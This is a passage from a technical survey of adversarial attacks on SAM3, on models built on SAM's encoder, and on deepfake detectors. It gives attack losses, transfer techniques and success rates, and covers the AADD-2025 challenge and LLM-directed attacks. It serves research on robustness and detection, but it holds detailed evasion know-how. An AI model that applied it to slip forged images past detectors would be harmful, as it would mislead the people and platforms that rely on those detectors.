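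Attacking only the presence score worked poorly, leaving an average precision of 57.34, compared with 37.45 when only the candidates' own scores were attacked. This is possibly because σ is nearly flat when the presence probability is close to 1, so the loss has little gradient there. The loss term that distorts the shared features contributed the most to the attack. An older attack on SAM's encoder, which Wang and colleagues adapted to SAM3, left an average precision of 21.76, only three points more than UCD. Much of the damage thus seems to come from distorting the shared features, with the presence score helping to turn it into missing objects.

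Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, designed a single perturbation to work whether SAM3 is prompted with phrases, clicks or boxes. For each object, their program tries several paraphrases, click positions and box sizes, and optimises against those that SAM3 responds to most strongly. The attack pushes the raw presence and candidate scores towards a fixed low value, equivalent to a probability of 1%, which avoids the flat part of the sigmoid. For video, it also makes SAM3's memory change differently from frame to frame than it would on the clean video.

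The table shows SAM3's mIoU before and after this attack at 10/255. The figures for clicks and boxes are averages over three datasets.

| Prompt | Video | Single images |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 68.5 → 0.0 | 87.5 → 0.1 |
| Click | 74.7 → 7.5 | 73.8 → 0.4 |
| Box | 83.9 → 35.3 | 87.6 → 5.4 |

The attack is least effective against box prompts, probably because a box gives the object's position and rough size even when the image features are corrupted. The result for phrase prompts may overstate the attack's effectiveness because it comes from SA-CO, the dataset on which the perturbation was computed. The tests with clicks and boxes used other datasets.

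The two SAM3 studies report very different results for UAP-SAM2. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered average precision only from 59.43 to 56.82, while Zhou and colleagues found that it lowered mIoU for phrases in video from 68.48 to 1.18. Zhou and colleagues used a larger perturbation budget, far more training images and 15 passes through them instead of one. UCD works far better at a budget of 8/255 than at 4/255, which suggests that such differences can decide whether an attack works at all. Neither study tests the other's attack, so their results don't show which attack is stronger.

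Wang and colleagues' perturbation also worked on the closely related SAM3.1, cutting average precision from 45.75 to 13.66. In 15-frame videos, perturbing the first 14 frames lowered SAM3's score on the clean last frame from 53.94 to 43.58. SAM3's memory carried some of the damage into the clean frame, but most of the accuracy returned as soon as the perturbation stopped.

### Models built on SAM's encoder

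Developers often adapt SAM to specialised tasks because its encoder is public and already trained. An attacker can use the same encoder as a surrogate for adapted models that are private. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) introduced one such attack, MUI-GRAT, which starts from a precomputed universal perturbation and uses the public model to refine it for each image.

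Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, search for a whole region of successful perturbations instead of a single one. Their attack, VeSCA, works as follows:

1. The program alters the image so that its features move away from the clean ones and towards the average features of 40 pictures from SAM's training data. This helps with images unlike those SAM was trained on, such as satellite pictures.
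2. It uses that result as the first corner of a tetrahedron, a shape whose four corners are all altered versions of the image.
3. It adds the other corners one at a time, keeping the tetrahedron as large as possible while making sure that mixtures of its corners also disrupt the encoder.
4. It builds four such tetrahedra and draws the final image from them at random.

A large region is more likely than a single point to overlap with the perturbations that fool an adapted model. The table compares VeSCA with MUI-GRAT and a standard momentum attack. All three use only SAM's public encoder and limit perturbations to about 10/255.

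| Adapted model and measure | Clean | Momentum attack | MUI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-Road: recall for roads in satellite images | 67.9% | 34.1% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| Grounded SAM: mAP for objects named in text | 51.3 | 42.1 | 32.8 | 28.9 |
| Shadow model: balanced error (higher is worse) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% | 13.2% |

The damage varies by task. The shadow model still labels most pixels correctly, with a balanced error of 13.2%. Balanced error averages the error rates for shadow and non-shadow pixels, so guessing would give 50%. Grounded SAM keeps more than half of its score. It gets its boxes from a separate object detector, Grounding DINO, which the attack does not target.

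SAM-Road lost the most, although its developers had retrained the entire encoder for roads. Retraining a public encoder for a new task therefore doesn't reliably remove its weaknesses, and keeping the finished model private doesn't prevent an attacker from preparing perturbations. Systems that share an encoder can also fail on the same altered image, so using one to check another gives less protection than using two unrelated models. The attacker still has to know or guess that a product uses SAM, and Qin and colleagues tested research models, not commercial services.

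All the measurements in this section come from digital images and video files, with perturbations that cover the whole picture. To use such a perturbation against a live camera, an attacker would have to alter the frames between the camera and the model. The experiments did not test printed patches or objects, so they don't show whether someone could hide an object from SAM by changing only the scene.

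## Attacks on a deepfake detector the attacker can inspect

A deepfake detector is usually easier to attack than an object detector or a segmentation model. Those models make many decisions per image, while a deepfake detector gives the whole image one score, which the attacker only has to push past a threshold.

That score also tends to rest on weak evidence. Small pixel changes barely affect the distinctive shape of a pedestrian, but a convincing fake may differ from a photograph only in faint traces, such as a regular pattern in the fine texture. A perturbation too small to see can hide those traces. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, found that fooling a deepfake detector took perturbations about a tenth the size of those needed to fool an ordinary image classifier. Both kinds of model make one decision per image, so the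 number of outputs does not explain the difference.

A flaw in the tested model may partly explain this result. When the researchers averaged the perturbations for 2,000 fake images, they found a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected that the model had learned to use a JPEG artefact in its training data.

### Carlini and Farid's five attacks

The main target was a classifier that another team had trained on about 720,000 images, half real and half from the image generator ProGAN. It also recognised fakes from ten generators it had never seen. Its AUC was 0.97 and stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring. An AUC below 0.5 means the model generally rates attacked fakes as more genuine than real images.

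Carlini and Farid began by looking for the smallest change δ that makes a fake image x pass as real:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖₂ + c · f(x + δ)

f is the model's "fake" score, and the program searches for a value of c at which the attack barely succeeds. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the model caught only 0.1% of fakes after changes with an L2 size of 0.1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, moves each colour value by about a fifteenth of a brightness level, so saving the image as an ordinary file would round it away.

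The attack changed pixels by one whole brightness level, so that an image file could store the changes, and repeatedly restored the pixels that mattered least. Changing 1% of the pixels made the detector classify half of the fakes as real. Changing 4% worked for 89.7% of them, and 11% for nearly all. Making real photographs look fake was harder, and succeeded half the time only when almost 7% of the pixels were changed.

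The table shows how far the AUC fell under four of the attacks.

| Attack | Access to the model | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change every pixel by at most one brightness level | Full | 0.966 | 0.0005 |
| Paste one noise patch onto every image | Full | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| Change the generator's input | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Change pixels by at most one level, using a surrogate | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

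The patch is universal, a visible square of 24 by 24 pixels that covers about 1% of the picture.

The attack on the generator's input changes how the face is generated instead of editing the finished picture. The generator, StyleGAN, takes one set of numbers for broad attributes such as pose and hair colour, and another for details such as freckles. Carlini and Farid searched for a single setting of the detail numbers that would make the detector accept faces as real, whatever their broad attributes. The resulting faces differ slightly from the originals but look just as realistic, and they contain no added noise for a filter to remove.

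For the attack without access to the target, the researchers trained their own smaller classifier as a surrogate. It was clearly worse than the target, with an AUC of 0.85, but perturbations made on it still pushed the target's performance well below chance. Both models were trained on ProGAN images, which probably helped the attack transfer. But later controlled tests by Mamede and colleagues found low transfer between deepfake detectors.

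Carlini and Farid also point out that a forger may not need an adversarial attack. Someone who wants a fake profile picture can use any realistic face, so if a website catches 90% of fakes, uploading ten different fakes will on average get one through.

Other work supports their main finding. *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors* (2020) reported that accuracy on deepfakes fell from over 95% to under 27% under attack. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues confirmed the weakness in newer models in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024). Mamede and colleagues tested two white-box attacks on 60 deepfake detectors, and the attacks succeeded on average 99.78% and 99.96% of the time.

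White-box access does not guarantee success with every attack. In *MIG-COW* (2026), PGD fooled two convolutional deepfake detectors only 58.31% of the time on average. MI-FGSM, a version with momentum, reached 91.00% on the same two models, so PGD's lower rate is probably due more to how it was set up than to the models' robustness.

### Attacking video frame by frame

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, attacked deepfake detectors for video. Many of these find the face in each frame, crop it and classify the crop as real or fake. The attack follows the same steps:

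1. The program finds and crops the face in a frame, using the same face tracker as the target.
2. It resizes the crop to the size the classifier expects and computes a loss from the raw scores for "fake" and "real":

 loss = max(z_fake − z_real, 0)

3. It changes the pixels of the crop in small steps until the classifier labels it real, within a budget of 16/255 and at most 100 steps.
4. It pastes the altered face back into the frame and moves on to the next one.

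The attack's loss reaches zero as soon as the "real" score equals the "fake" score, so the attack stops just past the decision boundary. For XceptionNet, one of the two classifiers tested, the largest pixel change in a frame averaged only about 1/255. Compressing the video can easily make the detector classify such a frame as fake again.

Hussain and colleagues' robust version uses expectation over transformation (EOT) to prevent this. At each step, the program makes 12 altered copies of the crop by blurring it, adding noise, shifting it by up to 20 pixels, or shrinking and enlarging it. It then lowers the average loss over the 12 copies. Compression is not among these transformations, but it also removes fine detail, so a perturbation that survives blurring and resizing has a good chance of surviving compression.

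They also tested an attacker who knows the face tracker but can only send images to the classifier and read the probabilities it returns. This attacker adds random noise δᵢ to the crop n times, records the probability p of "real" each time, and estimates the gradient from the results:

gradient ≈ (1/σn) Σᵢ δᵢ · p(x + σδᵢ)

Noise patterns that raise the probability get more weight, so the sum points roughly in the direction that makes the face look more real. The number σ sets the strength of the noise.

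The table gives the share of all frames the classifier labelled real in videos made with four face-manipulation methods. "Compressed" means the team saved each frame as a JPEG.

| Attack | XceptionNet, uncompressed | XceptionNet, compressed | MesoNet, uncompressed | MesoNet, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, plain | 99.85% | 58.46% | 98.15% | 92.72% |
| Full access, robust | 99.91% | 98.23% | 99.67% | 99.50% |
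| Queries only, plain | 94.73% | 63.69% | 85.92% | 78.18% |
| Queries only, robust | 96.19% | 83.94% | 86.43% | 78.33% |

These rates include frames that the classifiers would have missed anyway. This matters more for MesoNet, whose accuracy without an attack was only 77% to 90%, depending on the manipulation method.

UC San Diego's press release *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time* reports that, with full access to the detector, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on uncompressed video and 84.96% of the time on compressed video. When the attacker could only query the detector, the attack succeeded 86.43% of the time on uncompressed video and 78.33% of the time on compressed video.

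These four figures come from different set-ups. The last two are for MesoNet, and XceptionNet was easier to fool with query attacks. The 84.96% is for XceptionNet with perturbations of about 2/255, a size chosen for a fair comparison with the plain attack, which reached 74.69%. The unrestricted robust attack reached 98.23% with changes averaging about 3/255. Much of its lead over the plain attack's 58.46% therefore comes from larger perturbations, and the rest from the transformations.

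The robust attack also worked after compression with H.264, a common format for online video. At a very high compression level, it succeeded on 80.39% of frames against XceptionNet and 90.50% against MesoNet.

The robust version of the query attack needed an average of 2,153 queries per frame, so attacking a ten-second video at 30 frames per second would take about 650,000 queries. That would be difficult against a service that limits or monitors queries.

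Some deepfake detectors judge several frames together, which could in principle expose flickering between frames. Hussain and colleagues tested one that classifies seven frames at a time. With full access to the detector, the robust attack fooled it every time, even after compression, but the changes averaged about 15/255, close to the limit. When the attacker could only query the detector, the success rate on compressed video was 51.02%.

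### Twelve deepfake detectors at once

By 2026, deepfake detectors had become more varied, and many used large transformer models trained on general images. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) attacked 12 detectors at once in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*. They did this for ImageCLEF 2026, a competition to generate faces of particular people that would pass as real.

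The team generated 1,002 faces and computed one perturbation for each, with a budget of only 2/255. The attack is a 25-step version of PGD with momentum that lowers a weighted sum of the 12 "fake" scores:

L = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(x)

The weights wₖ give more influence to models that are harder to fool. Before each step, the program simulates JPEG compression at quality 80 and sometimes resizes the image at random, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel values. If a model still recognises a face as fake, the program doubles that model's weight for the image or runs a second attack starting from the first result.

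Eleven of the twelve models labelled at least 96% of the attacked faces as real, and the other labelled 83.4% as real. These rates cover all 1,002 faces, including any that a model would have labelled as real without an attack. Models trained on older face swaps could have missed many faces this way, since the team used a recent image generator.

The result is more informative for a transformer-based model that combines SigLIP and DINOv2, two general-purpose image models. Ordinary editing, such as JPEG compression or adjusting the colour distribution, got only 8% of the fakes past this model, while PGD got 96.9% past it.

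*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) offers a likely reason for the low initial rate. A deepfake detector built on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, stayed accurate under moderate blurring, resizing, compression and noise, apparently because it does not depend only on fine texture. Such detectors may therefore use image features that are harder to disrupt than those used by the detector Carlini and Farid attacked. PGD still works because the gradient shows how to change whatever features the detector uses.

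The model at 83.4% first passes the image through noise filters, which remove the visible content and keep only fine variations. Kim and colleagues initially blurred their perturbations. This worked well against models that look for unusual frequencies, but the evasion rate on the noise-filter model was 0%.

To see why, suppose a simple filter subtracts the average of a pixel's neighbours from the pixel itself. If the pixel is 100 and its neighbours average 98, the output is 2. A smooth perturbation that adds 2 to the pixel and its neighbours leaves the output at 2, so the perturbation never reaches the classifier. Adding 2 to the central pixel alone raises the output to 4. The attack worked again once the team replaced the blur with simulated compression.

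Cropping was a bigger obstacle. Kim and colleagues computed their perturbations for the whole image, and these lost much of their effect when a detector cropped to the face first, though the loss varied between models. They call evasion after a face crop "structurally infeasible", but they show only that a single perturbation of 2/255 could not work on both the full image and the crop. Hussain and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the crop itself, with a larger budget. Cropping therefore protects a detector mainly when the attacker doesn't expect it.

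In the competition, the faces evaded the organisers' deepfake detectors 90% of the time and the other teams' detectors 57.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues think the organisers' models probably resembled some of their 12 targets.

### Purification as a way to spot attacks

Kim and colleagues then tried to detect whether someone had attacked an image, regardless of the deepfake detector's verdict. Two early attempts did well in small tests but failed on the competition's 24,404 test images. One compared how eight models reacted to cropping, and wrongly flagged 87.2% of heavily compressed images as attacked. The other, which measured how unusual an image's internal features were, separated the classes perfectly on a few hundred images but missed all 1,002 of the team's own attacked faces at full scale.

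Purification, which means filtering an image to remove a possible perturbation, worked better. The team replaced each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood and measured how far the raw "fake" score f moved:

shift = |f(filtered image) − f(original image)|

The filter hardly changes the score of a normal photograph, but it can disrupt the precise pattern that an attack depends on. In a first test on one model, the filter changed the score by an average of 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones.

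Kim and colleagues compared six deepfake detectors that adapt the same general image model, CLIP, to the task in different ways. Only EFFORT gave a strong signal for most kinds of attacked image. The table shows its AUC for telling attacked images from others.

| Attacked images | No further compression | After JPEG at quality 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's competition entries | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Other AI-generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 |
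| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Reenactments | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The 0.98 is for attacks the team made itself, so the other rows are a better guide to attacks by strangers. At JPEG quality 70, the AUC for face swaps was 0.47, no better than guessing, and combining several filters did not help. Mavali and colleagues use a lower quality of 50 to simulate typical social media processing, so the method would probably fail on many shared images.

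It is also unclear why EFFORT works so much better than the other five. Kim and colleagues expected the strongest signal from models that left CLIP mostly unchanged, but a method that retrained about 1% of CLIP did worse than one that retrained all of it. An attacker who knew about the test could also try to keep the score steady under the filter. The researchers acknowledge that an attack designed for EFFORT might evade both the classifier and the test.

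### Methods that judge an image by how well a model can rebuild it

Some deepfake detectors have no trained classifier for an attacker to target. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, introduced one that makes use of how many image generators work. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, first generates a small set of numbers and then turns it into a picture with a decoder D. The decoder belongs to an autoencoder, whose other half, the encoder E, turns pictures into such numbers. AEROBLADE passes an image through both halves and measures how much it changes:

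Δ(x) = d( x, D(E(x)) )

The distance d compares the two pictures by their features in a neural network. A generated image came out of the decoder, so the autoencoder can rebuild it accurately. A photograph may contain details that the decoder can't reproduce, which gives a larger error. AEROBLADE computes this error with the autoencoders of several generators, keeps the smallest value, and labels the image as generated if that value is low. Without any training, it reached an average precision of 0.992 on images from seven generators.

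Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) argue in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that this design exposes the method to attack. The autoencoder takes the place of the classifier, and the method works best with the autoencoder that produced the image. A forger who used an open-source generator already has that autoencoder, so they have white-box access without knowing anything else about the defender. If the defender doesn't have the matching autoencoder, the fake passes without an attack unless another autoencoder reconstructs it well enough to expose it, in which case the attack has to transfer to that autoencoder.

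The attacker also has the easier direction. A fake passes if its reconstruction error rises, and the error has no upper limit. Demchenko and colleagues tried two ways of raising it with a perturbation η:

latent attack: maximise ‖E(x) − E(x + η)‖₂

pixel attack: maximise d( x + η, D(E(x + η)) )

The latent attack moves the encoded version of the image as far as possible from the original, so that the decoder reconstructs the image poorly. The pixel attack raises the reconstruction error directly, and is stronger but more noticeable.

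The team tested AEROBLADE and two later methods, HFI and RDD, on 300 generated and 100 real images. HFI and RDD correct for plain backgrounds, which any autoencoder can rebuild easily. The attacks lowered the AUC of all three methods to 0.5 or less at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. JPEG compression at quality 90 weakened the attacks slightly, but stronger compression did not protect the methods, because it also made unattacked fakes harder to detect.

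Transfer between autoencoders matters because the methods use only the smallest reconstruction error. Suppose three autoencoders rebuild a fake with errors of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, and the threshold is 0.035. If an attack raises only the first error, to 0.06, the smallest becomes 0.03 and the method still flags the image, so the attack has to raise the second error as well. Demchenko and colleagues computed perturbations on the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux, and found that attacking one weakened detection with all three. Methods that used only the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder generally resisted the attacks best.

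Even keeping the autoencoder secret may offer little protection. Midjourney has not published its autoencoder, but Ricker and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder gave the smallest error for more than 99% of Midjourney images. Demchenko and colleagues successfully used the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder to attack Midjourney images.

Calling every method of this kind "inherently vulnerable" may still be too strong. The full version of RDD also measures how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the encoded image. This second score became more useful as the perturbation grew, because the attack made the image look less like the generator's usual output. Adding the score clearly weakened the latent attack and slightly weakened the pixel attack. But the team tested it on only 100 Midjourney images and did not design an attack against both scores.

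Training a classifier on reconstruction errors does not protect a detector from these attacks. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked AEROBLADE as well as DIRE and LaRE², which both train such a classifier. With full access to the detector and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of all three to nearly 0% on images from four generators.

To see how faint the traces are, they divided the change that an attack causes in a method's features φ by the size of the features themselves:

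ρ = ‖φ(x_adv) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

For DIRE, ρ was about 0.9, so the attack changed the features by almost as much as their original size. Random noise with the same budget did much less harm, and DIRE kept an accuracy of about 85% on images from the generator Flux. The attack therefore depends on the pattern of the perturbation as well as on the weakness of the traces.

Jiang and colleagues also report that attacks transferred between the three methods, leaving accuracy at about 50%. Accuracy was at this level because the target detector put every image in the same class. The accuracy figure alone does not show whether the detector called everything real, which lets all the fakes through, or called everything fake, which catches them all but makes the detector useless because it also rejects every real photograph.

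Purification does not protect these methods, because it removes the traces they rely on. When Jiang and colleagues added noise to unattacked images and then cleaned them with a diffusion model, accuracy fell to 62.8% for DIRE, 53.8% for AEROBLADE and 51.1% for LaRE².

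## Attacks on a deepfake detector the attacker cannot inspect

A forger trying to get a fake past a website usually can't read the parameters of its deepfake detector. The forger could query the detector instead, but Hussain and colleagues' query attack needed about 2,000 queries per video frame. Most attacks on hidden detectors therefore rely on transfer from a surrogate model.

An early study, Neekhara and colleagues' *Adversarial Threats to Deepfake Detection* (2021), attacked four systems based on leading entries to the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Because these systems find and crop faces differently, the team used expectation over transformation (EOT) with random shifts, resizing and noise. They also found that a single universal perturbation could work across many frames and videos, and on systems not used to compute it. Mamede and colleagues point out that the four systems differed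 in architecture, face cropping and image processing all at once, so the study could not show which difference affected transfer.

### Transfer among 60 deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues designed their 60 deepfake detectors to separate these causes. They combined six backbones (three convolutional networks and three transformers) with two kinds of pretraining (on face recognition or on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs) and five training sets (one for each of four kinds of facial fake and one with all four).

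The team used each of the 60 models as a surrogate to alter 2,000 fake images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested the altered images on the other 59 models. This gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target for each attack. An attack succeeds if the target classified the image as fake before the attack and classifies it as real afterwards.

A version of AutoAttack and a margin attack with EOT had almost always worked with white-box access, but against other models they succeeded on average only 7.21% and 19.52% of the time, respectively. The margin attack may transfer better because it averages over small rotations and shifts, and because it continues past the threshold until the margin reaches −1, which is a "fake" score of about 0.27 if the threshold is 0.5.

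The targets are less safe than these averages suggest. Mamede and colleagues found that, with all 59 other models as surrogates, 96.37% of fakes had at least one altered version, from any surrogate and either attack, that fooled the target. The rate was still 64.48% after they excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or whose training data included all of the target's fakes.

The large gap between the average success rate of 19.52% and the combined rate of 64.48% shows that different surrogates often succeed on different images. If three surrogates all fooled the target on the same 30 of 100 faces, the average and combined rates would both be 30%. If each fooled it on a separate set of 30 faces, the average would still be 30%, but the combined rate would be 90%.

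The combined figure is an upper bound for these surrogates and attacks, because a forger who gets no feedback from the target can't tell which version will work. The stricter test leaves 30 or 40 surrogates per target, so two attacks produce 60 or 80 versions of each face. A forger who could upload them one at a time and see each result would reach the combined rate with far fewer queries than Hussain and colleagues needed. But the forger would first need dozens of surrogates. With only one upload per face, the success rate would probably be closer to the average.

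The stricter test also allows surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, which makes a large difference. Mamede and colleagues measured the effect of each shared property by comparing pairs of models that were otherwise matched. When measuring the effect of pretraining, for example, they held the backbone and training set fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate.

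| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Margin attack with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training set | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Both convolutional or both transformers, with different backbones | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The pretraining result suggests that a model keeps some of its original weaknesses after it is trained to recognise fakes, as with the models built on SAM's encoder. If a developer starts from a public model, a forger who guesses which one has an advantage. No group of models was reliably better as a surrogate for all the others, so a forger gains more from using a surrogate that resembles the target than from using any particular architecture.

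It is less clear why the two attacks depend on different properties. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models with the same backbone respond similarly to small changes, while models with the same training data learn to rely on the same unreliable cues. They did not test this directly, and they trained each configuration only once. *Deepfake Detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark of adversarial training, found that attacks can remain effective even when the surrogate and target differ in model and dataset.

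### Ways to raise transfer

A perturbation transfers poorly if it exploits details that only the surrogate has. Attackers use several techniques to make it less dependent on them.

**Momentum** adds up the gradients from earlier steps. MI-FGSM, the standard version, updates a running total g and moves the image x by its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

Here L is the loss that the attack raises, and μ controls how much earlier gradients count. With μ = 1, they all count equally. If the scaled gradients for one pixel over three steps are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, ordinary PGD reverses direction at the third step. The momentum attack continues in the same direction because the running total is still 0.7. Momentum therefore reduces the influence of brief reversals that may be specific to the surrogate.

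**Input variation** resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient calculation, so the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. A related method blurs the gradient. Both resemble EOT, but they are used to fool other models, whereas EOT is used to make the perturbation survive being photographed or converted to another file format.

An **ensemble** averages the loss over several surrogates, which favours changes that fool all of them. *MS-GAGA* (Ho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum and input variation, and gives more weight to surrogates that are harder to fool. It also makes a second version of each image, with the changes concentrated on the pixels that most affect the loss, and keeps whichever version better combines attack success with similarity to the original.

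**Integrated gradients** average the gradient along a path from a black image b to the actual image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + ξ(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dξ

Suppose a model's output rises one-for-one with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.8, the ordinary gradient is zero, so it gives the attack no direction. But the average slope along the path from 0 to 0.8 is 0.625, so the integrated gradient is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

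*MIG-COW* argues that integrated gradients suit transfer attacks because they depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the network is built. The same is true of the ordinary gradient with respect to the image, so any advantage more likely comes from averaging gradients along the path.

The MIG-COW attack averages the surrogates' integrated gradients and adds a second direction meant to capture weaknesses specific to individual models. This second direction is a mixture of the same gradients with their shared part removed. For two surrogates whose gradients have the same length and partly agree, it is the difference between the two gradients, so adding it gives one surrogate more weight and the other less.

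### The AADD-2025 challenge

Researchers studying transfer usually choose their own images and targets, so their success rates are hard to compare. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge that gave 13 teams the same task. The teams received 1,403 generated images (693 high quality, 710 low quality) from diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and GANs such as StyleGAN. They had to make four deepfake detectors classify the images as real without changing them too visibly.

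The teams could inspect two of the models, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121. The other two stayed hidden until the final evaluation. One was a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and the other was a DenseNet-121 that examines an image's frequencies (computed with the discrete cosine transform, or DCT) instead of its pixels. The score adds up the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and the altered image for every success:

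score = Σ_models Σ_images SSIM(original, altered) · [1 if the model says "real", otherwise 0]

An altered image with a similarity of 0.9 that fools three of the four models earns 2.7 points. A high total score is not evidence that an attack transfers to the hidden models, because a perfect attack on the two open models alone, with no visible change, would earn 2 × 1,403 = 2,806 points, more than any team scored. MR-CAS won with 2,740, followed by Safe AI with 2,709 and RoMa with 2,679.

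Some of the leading attacks transferred poorly, including RoMa's. Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025), in *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*, report success rates of 98.57% and 98.00% on the open models but only 3.21% on the hidden ViT-B/16 and 3.85% on the DCT model. The team had trained its own ViT-B/16 as a surrogate, so matching the architecture was not enough for the attack to transfer. They suspect that differences in training were the cause, since the organisers had trained the hidden models on an additional set of real faces.

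On the high-quality images, RoMa used larger perturbations and input variation, and it fooled the hidden transformer 40 times out of 693. On the low-quality images, where the changes were almost invisible, it succeeded 5 times out of 710. The two sets differ in resolution, attack method and perturbation size, so the comparison does not isolate any one cause.

*MIG-COW* directly compares four attacks on the challenge's images and models. All four used the two open models as surrogates, with 25 steps and a budget of about 5/255. MIG combines momentum with integrated gradients, without MIG-COW's second direction.

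| Attack | Open models, average success | Hidden ViT-B/16 | Hidden DCT model | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.31% | 0.50% | 7.98% | 0.930 | 1,655 |
| MI-FGSM | 91.00% | 3.42% | 9.10% | 0.910 | 2,485 |
| MIG | 93.48% | 3.64% | 9.90% | 0.917 | 2,577 |
| MIG-COW | 99.96% | 3.50% | 10.83% | 0.914 | 2,747 |

Momentum helped on both hidden models, but integrated gradients and the second direction added little. MIG-COW's average success rate on them was 7.16%, compared with 6.77% for MIG. Most of MIG-COW's lead in the score came from the open models.

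Adding a publicly available ViT-B/16 as a third surrogate lowered MIG-COW's success on the hidden ViT-B/16 from 3.50% to 1.50%. The extra model had not been trained on the challenge's fakes and recognised only about 70% of them. The team concluded that a surrogate needs to behave like the target, and that a shared architecture doesn't guarantee this.

The team entered the version with the extra surrogate. Its score of 2,709 is exactly the same as Safe AI's, so it is probably Safe AI's entry. If so, its 1.50% is hard to reconcile with Battiato and colleagues' statement that the two best entries transferred well "even against Vision Transformers". The score of 2,747 in the table would have beaten the winner, but it was calculated after the organisers released their evaluation code.

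The winning attack seems to have transferred. MR-CAS used latent diffusion inversion, which recovers the numbers a diffusion model needs to rebuild a picture. An attack can then alter those numbers instead of the pixels. Battiato and colleagues report similarities of 0.74 to 0.93 for the best entries. RoMa's similarity was 0.93 and the presumed Safe AI entry's was 0.92, so the 0.74 probably belongs to MR-CAS.

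At that similarity, a score of 2,740 requires about 3,700 successes. The two open models can account for at most 2,806 of these, so at least about 900 were on the hidden models, almost a third of the attempts on them. This is an estimate from the published totals, but it supports the organisers' conclusion that attacks on the latent numbers did better than attacks on pixels. The winner's lead was small because the score penalised its loss of similarity.

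### Attacks that language models direct

Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, use language models to choose the settings of an attack for each image:

1. A vision-language model describes the face and marks areas where changes might matter most.
2. A language model sets the initial perturbation budget and the settings for five attacks. These make small changes across the picture, alter a few influential pixels, warp the face slightly, vary the image's frequencies during optimisation, or shuffle and rotate blocks of it during optimisation.
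3. The program runs all five attacks on three convolutional surrogates.
4. It searches for the best mixture of the resulting perturbations, δ = Σ wₖδₖ, where the weights wₖ are not negative and add up to 1. If none of the five perturbations exceeds the budget, the mixture can't exceed it either.
5. The language model adjusts the settings for another round. If progress stalls, the program raises the budget, up to 16/255, and accepts a lower similarity.
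6. After five rounds, the program keeps the acceptable image that the surrogates rate as most likely to be real.

Korgialas and colleagues compared 13 attacks on images from AADD-2025. The hidden targets were two transformers the team had trained, a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-B. The table gives the success rates of six attacks, including ARMOR, the team's earlier system with three attacks and two surrogates. The last column gives the similarity of the low-quality images that fooled ViT-B/16.

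| Attack | ViT-B/16, low quality | Swin-B, low quality | ViT-B/16, high quality | Swin-B, high quality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 6.8% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.743 |
| MS-GAGA | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.758 |
| TI-FGSM (blurred gradients) | 15.1% | 13.8% | 8.8% | 7.6% | 0.904 |
| AutoAttack's PGD | 19.6% | 18.3% | 14.9% | 13.1% | 0.559 |
| ARMOR | 39.6% | 37.1% | 28.3% | 25.9% | 0.698 |
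| ARMOR++ | 44.3% | 40.8% | 32.1% | 28.7% | 0.691 |

MS-GAGA did no better than MI-FGSM here. Ho and colleagues had reported far higher success rates, but they tested only convolutional targets, and their program chose between versions of an image by checking which ones fooled the target. Korgialas and colleagues allowed no queries to the hidden models before the final test.

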